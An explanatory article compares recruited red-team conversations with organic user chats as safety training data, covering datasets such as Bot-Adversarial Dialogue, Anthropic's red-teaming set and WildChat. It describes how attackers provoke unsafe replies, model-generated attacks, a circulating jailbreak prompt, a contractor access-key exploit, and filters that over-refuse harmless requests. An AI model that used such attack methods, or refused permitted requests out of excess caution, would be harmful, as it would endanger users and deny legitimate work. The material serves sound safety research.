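# Adversarial and organic chatbot conversations as safety training data

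## The two kinds of conversation and why developers train on them

A chatbot built on a language model learns to write from large collections of human text, and along with grammar and facts it picks up insults, prejudice and bad advice. Developers try to correct this afterwards by collecting conversations in which a chatbot replied badly, having people mark the bad replies, and using the marked examples to train either the chatbot or a filter between it and the user. The conversations come mainly from people whom a developer recruits to make the chatbot fail and from members of the public who use a released chatbot for their own purposes.

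Suppose a company pays a tester to make its chatbot say something offensive. She complains about noisy neighbours, mentions where they come from and asks whether people from there are all like that. On the sixth message, the bot agrees and adds an insult of its own. She marks the reply unsafe and starts another chat. The same evening, a man who has lost his job and is not testing the bot tells it that his family would be better off without him. The bot replies that he is thoughtful to consider the family's budget.

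The tester's chat is recruited adversarial data, meaning conversations with people who were asked, and usually paid, to make the chatbot say something harmful. Her work is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a model for failures so that developers can measure or fix them. The man's chat is organic data, meaning conversations with people who used a deployed chatbot for their own reasons, whether friendly or hostile.

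The two replies also fail in different ways. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a bot that produces harmful content itself, a bot that goes along with a user's harmful remark, and a bot that gives unsafe advice in an emergency. Its example of unsafe advice comes from a study of voice assistants, in which a participant told Siri about taking the painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks were allowed that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking until ten was fine. Siri's reply contains nothing offensive, so a filter that read it alone would not flag it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes a similar point about users' requests, which can look ordinary until one reads them alongside earlier signs of distress. Developers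 therefore collect whole conversations as well as offensive sentences.

### Origin, not content

The two kinds of conversation are defined by how they came about, because content is a poor guide to origin. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) to goad bots into unsafe replies, yet about 60% of the messages in the resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, are labelled "safe". Unsafe messages are not always attacks. The training data of *AprielGuard* (2025), a recent safety filter, includes about 59,000 unsafe examples labelled "non-adversarial" and about 21,000 safe ones labelled "adversarial". In that dataset, "adversarial" describes the prompt, regardless of who wrote it or why.

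A hostile organic conversation is one in which a member of the public attacks, tests or abuses a chatbot unasked. It counts as organic because nobody commissioned it, even if it reads like a paid tester's. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, studied chats from the public website of BlenderBot 3, a Meta research chatbot, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They put a conversation in the hostile group if an automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and in the standard group otherwise. About a quarter of the conversations fell in the hostile group. The researchers call the split relatively arbitrary. They also call the hostile group "adversarial", the word the 2020 paper uses for paid attacks, so someone reading both papers can easily confuse the two kinds of data.

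Selection also blurs the distinction between organic and adversarial conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a test set called Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI assembled from real users' prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. Although each prompt is organic, the set no longer resembles ordinary traffic.

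### Where the data goes

Marked conversations can train a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a message or reply safe or unsafe. In a system that Xu and colleagues tested in 2020, the classifier read each user message and each reply the bot proposed. If it flagged either one, the system sent a stock sentence or changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. Current systems work in much the same way. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which read a prompt before it reaches the chatbot so that the system can block it or issue a warning.

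A developer can improve a separate filter without changing the chatbot, but the filter needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave the filter out. A chatbot can answer a sensitive question with a neutral account of several views, as Chu and colleagues point out, while a binary filter has less room for borderline cases.

Developers can use the same conversations for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general language model to a particular job. In the direct method, the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the good replies, and may also lower the probability of the bad ones or replace them with safe ones. In the indirect method, the developer trains a reward model on human judgments to score replies, then uses its scores to guide the chatbot's training. People can carefully judge only a limited number of replies, but a reward model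 can score all of them, including ones the chatbot has just produced. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used a reward model to extend sparse human feedback to every example in their training data, though they acknowledged that it might mislabel some.

Users can deliberately corrupt a chatbot that learns from them, as Microsoft discovered in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot whose website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Trolls, users who feed toxic messages or false labels to such a system, had Tay posting racist and sexist slurs within a day, and Microsoft took it offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Any developer who trains on organic data has to assume that some of the people supplying it want the training to go wrong.

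### Why the same classifier can score 93 or 46

The base rate is the share of replies in a set of conversations that are unsafe. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of BlenderBot 3's replies judged 0.59% inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in hostile ones. Conversations like the one with the man who lost his job are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. That figure counts all such messages, whether or not the reply was bad.

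At such rates plain accuracy is useless as a measure. Where 1% of replies are unsafe, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report recall, the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged replies that really are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

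The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Unsafe F1 is the F1 score for the unsafe class, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It checks 10,000 replies from ordinary use and 10,000 from chats with recruited testers. In this invented example, 1% of the replies in the first set are unsafe, compared with 40% in the second.

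| | Ordinary use | Recruited testers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 100 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 90 | 3,600 |
| Safe replies flagged | 198 | 120 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 31% | 97% |
| Unsafe F1 | 46 | 93 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but its F1 halves in ordinary use because safe replies are so common there that even a 2% error rate produces more false alarms than there are unsafe replies. More than two-thirds of the replies it blocks there are harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A system that acts on every false alarm will over-refuse, meaning it will refuse or deflect harmless requests.

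The table generously holds the classifier's error rates fixed. In practice they change too, because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Chu and colleagues at a Taiwanese telecommunications laboratory ran Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan and found that it missed 58 of the unsafe ones, or 44%. About 69% of the misses took the form of a mock-innocent "gossip" question common on Taiwanese forums. After fine-tuning on local data, recall rose from 56% to 94% and F1 from 68 to 97. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, so these results are for closely matched data. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of real users' prompts, the improved model scored 64.5, which is well below 97 but above the 53.8 reported for the original Llama Guard.

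Developers also choose what share of their training data is unsafe. The same team trained one version with 7% unsafe prompts and another with an even split. The 7% version wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe prompts, compared with 0.9% for the other, but caught slightly fewer unsafe ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 7% version also had about seven times as many examples. The paper's description of 7% as the natural rate is also not quite accurate. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts were machine-written variants, and most of the rest came from a bulletin board. The actual chatbot logs contained about 21,000 prompts. An automatic screen narrowed down which of these annotators read, and they confirmed 48 as unsafe.

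### Should training data resemble use, or seek out failure?

One intuition is that a chatbot should learn from conversations like those it will have. Xu and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that crowdworkers may pick different topics from real users, so a chatbot that learned safety only from crowdworkers may not stay safe with real users. OpenAI's early experience supports this intuition. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that real misuse also included forms it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Existing benchmarks often failed to reflect what the company saw in practice.

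Designers are poorly placed to guess what users will try. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, a 2026 analysis of more than 17,000 messages to educational chatbots, found that 92% of the failures in which a bot gave away the answer occurred on bots whose instructions forbade it. Teachers who test a bot tend to act like cooperative students rather than students looking for a shortcut. The paper recommends continuing to test adversarially, but with attacks that earlier users actually tried.

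Organic data can also be cheap. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020) studied a deployed role-playing game and found that reaching a given accuracy cost over eight times as much with crowdworkers' dialogue as with unpaid players' dialogue, even after counting the advertising that attracted the players. That result concerns the quality of dialogue, though, and a player who writes good dialogue may never prompt a dangerous reply.

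If failures are rare in actual use, a developer who waits for them will collect very few and may never see the worst. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* for sending people to look for them. Their system continued stories, and a classifier filtered out continuations in which someone was injured. In an ordinary sample, 2.4% of continuations were injurious, compared with 46% of the training examples that contractors wrote to fool the classifier. After the classifier was trained on such attacks, contractors without special tools needed 44 minutes instead of 20 to find a new failure. On ordinary text the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples both before and after this training, so a test on ordinary text alone would have shown no gain. The strict setting that kept misses this low also made the classifier reject about a quarter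 of harmless continuations.

A random sample of conversations can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears in none of *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of one million will therefore miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations about 90% of the time, yet that failure will occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which a model looks safe in a small trial but gives out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

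A clean test result is weak evidence about rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 ordinary prompts that produces no harmful reply. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass this test as one that fails once in 2,000, so a pass barely helps to distinguish them. A well-aimed attack can provide much stronger evidence. If it works nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one, a single failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from the ordinary prompts. An attack that works equally often on both models provides no evidence about which one is safe, even if its success rate is high.

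OpenAI now uses the two kinds of data for different purposes in testing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses representative user traffic to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. It keeps red-teaming for failures too rare to measure this way, which it puts at fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The two kinds are harder to separate in training, because examples of both shape the same model.

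Two controlled comparisons from outside safety research suggest a possible trade-off between adversarial and ordinary data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either normally or to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of outside tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared ordinary data with adversarial data collected over many rounds against a model that the researchers kept updating. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds, but adversarial data was noticeably ahead by the twentieth. That lead appeared on a test that pooled examples from all the collection methods, including the adversarial ones. On outside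 datasets, the models performed about equally well.

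## How adversarial conversations are collected

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, paid people to attack a classifier before they paid anyone to attack a chatbot. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted a method from secure programming in which some people build a system and others look for its faults. They first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that had already been labeled for toxicity. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe. The researchers added the successful messages to the training data, trained a new classifier and had crowdworkers attack that one.

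The researchers collected 1,000 offensive messages in each of three rounds. The instructions defined a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points per session, which did not affect their pay. They had two attempts at each point, so they could learn something about the classifier from a failed first attempt. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages without a classifier to beat.

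| | No classifier to beat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | – | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. That rule explains little of the fall in scores, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the new classifier but not the old one. Workers had to stop swearing and rely on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. In a hand check of 100 messages from each method, 60% of the freely written ones were bullying, compared with 28% of those from the first adversarial round. Attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. Because workers write whatever the current classifier misses, adversarial messages are a poor measure of how often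 each kind of abuse occurs.

Dinan and colleagues took the safe examples from a different source, friendly chats in which crowdworkers got to know each other, and mixed nine safe examples with each offensive message. A classifier trained on this mixture could partly learn to tell small talk about hobbies from the writing of people trying to beat a machine.

In a further round, workers saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive next message. Their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds, which evaluated each message alone. Context lets people write harmful messages with harmless words. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is cruel as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. Humans still wrote everything in these conversations, so the data contained no chatbot failures.

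### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

In 2020, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with bots to collect the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset. Workers were told to talk naturally while trying to provoke unsafe replies. Each conversation had 14 messages, seven from each side, and the worker always wrote first. The worker labeled each reply with an estimate of how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. Three other people later checked the labels. A separate group sorted the offensive messages into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive language.

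The dataset contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labelled offensive, and bots wrote roughly a third of those. Workers got no offensive replies in about a fifth of the conversations and three or more in 1,671 conversations.

The workers chatted with ten bots. The share of offensive replies ranged from 10% for a bot with a safety classifier to 90% for one that the researchers had steered towards hostility. The researchers caution against ranking the bots by these figures, because the workers' skill changed during the collection. About 97% of the replies came from versions of a single model, the original BlenderBot, so the mistakes in BAD that a classifier can learn from are mostly the kinds that BlenderBot made in 2020.

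### What made the workers effective

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression to find out which features of the task produced unsafe replies. The method estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. If *p* is the probability of an unsafe reply, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a factor, such as the number of tasks a worker has accepted. Raising *x*₁ by one multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by e to the power *b*₁. Converted in this way, the published coefficients give the following multipliers.

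| Factor | Reply unsafe, according to later raters | Reply unsafe, according to the worker | Worker's own message unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 1.21 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| Each message further into the chat | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Each further task accepted | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Each task in the worker's final total | 1.06 | 1.11 | no clear effect |

Workers often began by swearing at the bot, which produced little of value because existing classifiers already caught profanity. The new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive topics instead. Workers then wrote fewer unsafe messages and received more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers' own tags, but rose by only about a fifth according to the later raters. Someone who has spent a whole chat trying to cause a failure may be quick to count a borderline reply as one, and people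 often disagree about such replies anyway.

The odds of an unsafe reply rose about fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last. The researchers believe that workers were learning the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to, and they recommend chats long enough to allow this. The rise may also have come from the workers' own messages, which became more offensive as a chat went on. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 13% of safe ones. The regression did not control for the tone of the worker's message, so it cannot separate this effect from workers' growing skill.

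Workers also improved from one task to the next, and the successful ones tended to stay. To separate these effects, one analysis used only each worker's first task. Workers who went on to accept more tasks had already drawn more unsafe replies in that first one. This self-selection makes collection cheaper, but a few people's habits can dominate the data as a result.

### A shortcut in the order of turns

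Workers opened every BAD chat, so they wrote the odd-numbered messages and the bots wrote the even-numbered ones. The dataset's counts imply that about 54% of the workers' messages are offensive, compared with 24% of the bots' replies. A classifier that receives the whole conversation can therefore use a message's position to help predict whether it is offensive, regardless of what the message says.

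A rule that used only turn order, flagging every odd-numbered message in BAD, would catch 70% of the offensive messages, and 54% of the messages it flagged would be offensive. That gives an unsafe F1 of about 61. The team's best classifier not trained on BAD scored 61.5 on BAD's test portion. Training on BAD raised the score to 80.8, so turn order alone cannot account for the result, but it could account for some of the gain. A test portion with the same turn order would not reveal whether the classifier relied on it.

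Such a classifier would be too lenient with the bot's replies, which a developer most wants to check, because they fall on the turns it has learned to treat as safe. If the bot opened the conversation with a greeting, the classifier would instead be too lenient with the human's messages. A developer can weaken the link between turn number and label by removing the first message from half of the training conversations, or by showing the classifier only the last few messages, which hides the turn number in longer chats. Neither remedy stops a classifier from recognising a crowdworker's style. Reporting separate scores for human messages and bot replies would show how much the classifier relies on who is speaking.

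### Three kinds of paid conversation

BAD contains only conversations in which people were trying to cause trouble. Google collected a wider range for the safety training of LaMDA, a dialogue model from 2022. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the model, each five to ten turns long, in which they talked naturally, raised sensitive topics, or deliberately tried to make it break Google's written safety objectives. Three other people judged each reply against those objectives, and a reply passed only if, for each objective, at least two of them found no violation.

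The participants in the natural conversations were paid to talk and had no need of their own for the model, so these conversations are not organic data. They are still a useful control, because a developer who keeps the model and the rules for judging replies the same can see how much the instruction to attack changes the failures that people find. When paid attacks are compared with strangers' conversations on a public website, the people, their motives and often the model differ too. Google's safety test, however, used held-out conversations from the adversarial collection, so its scores are weak evidence of how safe the model was in natural ones.

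### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a much larger adversarial collection. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Before each attack, workers wrote a short description of their plan. They then kept to one topic, usually for no more than four exchanges, and rated their success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of several models they were attacking. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

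At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave her two chances to find a failure and gave Anthropic pairs of replies for training a reward model. The researchers left "harmful" undefined so that workers would use their own judgment. Choosing between two replies is quick, but it shows only which is worse, and both may be harmless or both dangerous. BAD instead tags each reply separately, which is more useful for a classifier that must block or allow individual replies.

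The need for training data also determined which models the workers attacked. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on one version of the largest model, because the researchers used comparisons from that version to train the reward model. The totals therefore don't measure how easy each model was to attack.

Most workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying by the set encouraged them to work quickly. Some reused one sentence as a template, changing a word or two each time, which produced many attacks but little new information. About 50 people, roughly 15% of the workers, produced about 80% of the collection. Ganguli and colleagues found that adjusting for prolific and unusually skilled workers did not significantly change their comparison of the models, but statistical adjustment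 cannot add topics that those 50 people never thought of.

Some gaps in the collection are known. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers observed no attacks that involved writing it. In their own informal testing, they also found a successful type of attack that the collection lacks. Some workers asked for dangerous technical information without showing the expertise to judge whether the answer would work. Among the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25. More conversations from the same pool of workers would probably not close these gaps, and the researchers suggest bringing in specialists.

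Paid attackers and the people who review their work also have to read what the models produce. Anthropic warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a harmful passage and skip it, and they were in an online group with one another and the research staff. In surveys, participants generally reported low levels of negative emotion, and some reviewers called the work fun. But the reviewers' survey was optional and came only after ten tasks, so it may have missed people who found the work distressing and left.

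### Models that play the attacker

A language model can write far more attacks than human workers can, without exposing workers to the replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a system built from Gopher, DeepMind's large language model. One copy of Gopher wrote messages, and another, prompted to act as a chatbot, replied. A smaller version trained on BAD then judged whether each reply was offensive in the context of the conversation. General-purpose filters that ignored the earlier messages were inaccurate.

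*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the approach with smaller models, using GPT-2 to attack BlenderBot and a classifier trained on BAD to detect offensive replies. It tested four ways to produce attacks: giving GPT-2 a general instruction, giving it a sample of earlier attempts to imitate, training it on attempts that had worked, and training it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reply was classified as offensive.

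These systems still depend on recruited people, because the judge is trained on their labels of what counts as offensive. If BAD's workers overlooked a kind of harm, the judge is likely to miss it too, and the attacks are unlikely to target it. Reinforcement learning also rewards the attacking model whenever the judge flags a reply, even by mistake. Thousands of "successful" attacks may then reflect the judge's errors more than the chatbot's faults, so people still need to check a sample. This risk is probably greater for Gopher than for BlenderBot, since BlenderBot's replies make up most of BAD.

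Developers can also create training data from written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company revised a filter that had blocked too many harmless biology questions on one of its 2026 models. Anthropic rewrote the rules for prohibited and allowed content, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then developed new training data from the rules and retrained the filter, which allowed more harmless requests while still generally catching harmful ones. Recruited attackers are a poor source of harmless questions that sound dangerous, because they aren't paid to write them.

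### Paid collection in 2025 and 2026

Some outside testers now earn money for each weakness they find. Anthropic offers bug bounties for flaws in its classifiers through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. Testers in such programs earn nothing for repeating a template that has already been reported. A developer who wants training data may still need to pay for ordinary conversations, since bounty reports contain few of the failed attempts that provide examples of safe replies for training a classifier.

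Paid conversation has become a large business, and red-teaming is only one part of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges on the company's human-feedback platforms. BAD, for comparison, contains about 39,000 bot replies. The 133 million figure covers all traffic on the platforms, not just adversarial conversations.

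During those eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping build biological weapons did not run on this traffic. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many lacked adequate screening. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The Next Web reported that, in a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work.

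Anthropic later used a Claude model to search every human message from the period for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model marked as high risk, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

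Real misuse is hardest to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts, because a tester's job is to write what a malicious user would write. The random sample is also small. If 5% of the red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would have contained none about one time in five.

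## How conversations are collected from ordinary users, and what they contain

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 because paid conversations are expensive to collect at scale and may not reflect what real users talk about. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a site open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. Under those terms, Meta could release conversations for research, and users were not to share names, addresses or other personal information. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, read "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research", and users had to untick it to keep a conversation out of the collection. Software removed identifying details before crowdworkers read the text or Meta trained on it.

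Far more conversations are probably collected when the box is ticked by default than when it is left empty, some of them from people who never noticed it. Those who did notice may have unticked it for the chats they most wanted to keep private, so the most personal conversations are probably less common in the data than on the site.

The site also filtered conversations much as the 2020 system did, changing the subject when a user's message or a proposed reply looked unsafe. Its filter combined a list of keywords with a classifier trained partly on BAD. The unsafe replies in the logs are therefore the ones that the filter missed. The bot gave fixed replies to users who mentioned harming themselves or asked about medical matters such as covid.

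### Standard and hostile conversations

For the 2023 paper, Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 of these conversations, held between 5 August and 17 November 2022 and containing about 5.2 million messages. A cutoff of 5% flagged messages put 60,128 conversations in the hostile group and 167,509 in the standard group. They also tried cutoffs of 2% and 1%. Crowdworkers judged a sample of messages from both sides.

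| Cutoff for "hostile" | Hostile conversations | Inappropriate user messages (standard / hostile) | Unsafe bot replies (standard / hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% flagged | 60,128 (26%) | 4.8% / 23.0% | 0.59% / 2.4% |
| More than 2% flagged | 94,513 (42%) | 2.9% / 17.9% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| More than 1% flagged | 106,908 (47%) | 2.6% / 16.2% | 0.3% / 1.8% |

The size of the hostile group depends heavily on the cutoff, partly because the cutoff determines how many flags a conversation of a given length needs. At 5%, one flag is enough to classify a 19-message conversation as hostile, while a 40-message conversation needs three. At 1%, one flag is enough for any conversation of up to 99 messages. Longer conversations also give the filter more chances to flag a message, correctly or not. At the 1% cutoff, hostile conversations average 31 messages and standard ones about 16, so the hostile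 label partly reflects length.

Changing the cutoff affects the sizes of the groups more than the contrast between them. At every cutoff, users in the hostile group sent inappropriate messages about five or six times as often as users in the other group, and the bot replied to them unsafely four to six times as often. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the messages from users in the hostile group were inappropriate.

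Because the standard group is much larger than the hostile group, the rates at the 5% cutoff imply that it still contains about a third of all inappropriate user messages and nearly two-fifths of the bot's unsafe replies. A developer who discarded the hostile conversations to avoid trolls would lose most of the unsafe replies. Keeping only the hostile conversations would leave out about 11,600 unsafe replies that occurred in mostly civil ones.

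### What drew people to the site

The mix of users also depended on how people heard about BlenderBot 3. Before the launch, Meta attracted a small group with advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these users were much less hostile than later users, set off the filter less often and talked less about divisive politics. The launch brought news stories and social media posts, and many conversations then turned to political disputes, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive.

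The paper gives no figures for this change, and the published ratings do not clearly show it. Shuster and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages in the advertising period to be bad, and 42% of those, or 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The equivalent figure for August to November is 10.3%. The researchers may have sampled the two periods differently, and a conversation about politics can be hostile without being rude, so their observation could still be correct. But it is hard to tell from these ratings how large the effect was.

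A site's design also affects how users behave. Xu and colleagues found that giving the bot a friendly cartoon face helped draw people into friendly conversations. In an earlier role-playing game, where players earned points for staying in character, most behaved well. The 26% figure comes from one research demo in the months after a widely reported launch, so other chatbots may attract a very different share of hostile users.

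### How many replies a developer must label

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 unsafe bot replies for training and labels randomly chosen replies to find them. If a share *p* of the replies is unsafe, the developer must label about 1,000 / *p* of them.

| Source of replies | Share unsafe | Replies to label |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, standard conversations | 0.59% | 169,000 |
| BlenderBot 3, hostile conversations | 2.4% | 42,000 |
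| BAD, all bots | about 27% | 3,750 |

The BAD figure is based on rounded shares that Xu and colleagues gave in 2020. Bots wrote half of all messages and a third of the offensive ones, which made up 40% of the total. The dataset's more detailed counts give 24%, which would raise the number to about 4,200. The organic figures are also rough. Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages from the BlenderBot 3 site, and roughly half were the bot's, so the 0.59% is probably based on only about 30 unsafe replies.

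On these figures, labelling BAD is about 45 times as productive as labelling standard conversations and 11 times as productive as labelling hostile ones. Provocation explains only part of the gap, because the bots and the labelling rules also differed. BAD consists mainly of replies from the original BlenderBot, while BlenderBot 3 was a newer model behind a filter trained on BAD. One bot in BAD had a safety classifier, and about 10% of its replies were offensive. At that rate the developer would need to label 10,000 replies to find 1,000 offensive ones, a quarter of the number needed from hostile organic conversations. BAD's raters estimated how many people would find a reply unsafe, whereas the BlenderBot 3 raters marked replies as good or bad and gave a reason.

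Standard and hostile conversations are easier to compare because both involved the same bot, filter and raters. Hostile users appear to raise the rate about fourfold, though the two groups also talked about different things.

The calculation covers only the cost of labelling, not the cost of paying people to hold the BAD conversations. The organic conversations were free to collect, but with three raters per reply, finding 1,000 failures in standard conversations would take about half a million judgments. The obvious shortcuts would miss many unsafe replies. Users marked only 2,272 replies as inappropriate, although the crowdworkers' rates imply that the logs contain about 31,000 unsafe ones. Running the site's own filter over the logs would not help much, since it had already let those replies through.

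### Two public collections of a million conversations

Researchers outside the large companies have collected organic data by offering free access to chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, put two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing to a statement about data collection and confirming that agreement. Between April 2023 and May 2024, visitors from about 205,000 internet addresses held just over a million conversations. Before releasing the conversations, the researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details in about ten languages. They also replaced internet addresses with codes, though they acknowledge that the codes could be used to link conversations by the same person.

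For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations between April and August 2023 on a site that let visitors try 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, and the researchers published leaderboards of the models to keep them interested. Accepting the site's terms of use counted as consent to release the conversations. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones for safety research.

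Both teams ran automatic filters over the text. In WildChat, at least one of two filters flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbots' replies. Both filters flagged only 3.73% of users' messages. The researchers checked examples that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, so neither filter was adequate alone. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a single filter from OpenAI flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. This is a percentage of conversations, so it can't be compared with WildChat's percentages of messages.

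Most of this content is sexual. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's filter found in WildChat and appears in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations. Some of it comes from a few people reusing the same prompt. "Narotica", a prompt that circulated online for getting around a chatbot's restrictions, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. It drew a flagged reply 62% of the time. Training a classifier on every copy would mostly teach it to recognise that one prompt.

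A flag is also weak evidence that the user was attacking the chatbot. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M for insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules, and compared the results with the flags from OpenAI's filter. Together, the two methods flagged 4.96% of messages, but after checking samples for false alarms, the researchers estimated that only 0.90% of all messages mistreated the chatbot. When only OpenAI's filter had marked a message as harassment or hate, the target was the chatbot just 8% of the time. Most of the other messages asked it to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. The 0.90% estimate may be too low, since four of 29 messages that neither method had flagged turned out to be hostile. The split between standard and hostile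 BlenderBot 3 conversations may have a similar weakness, because it is also based on counting flags, regardless of whom a message was aimed at.

### What people do on a model-testing site

Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to see what the models would do. Some conversations followed the same template so closely that Zheng and colleagues suspect a script submitted them in bulk. Visitors also treated the models differently. OpenAI's filter flagged something the user wrote in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with about 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B, the site's default.

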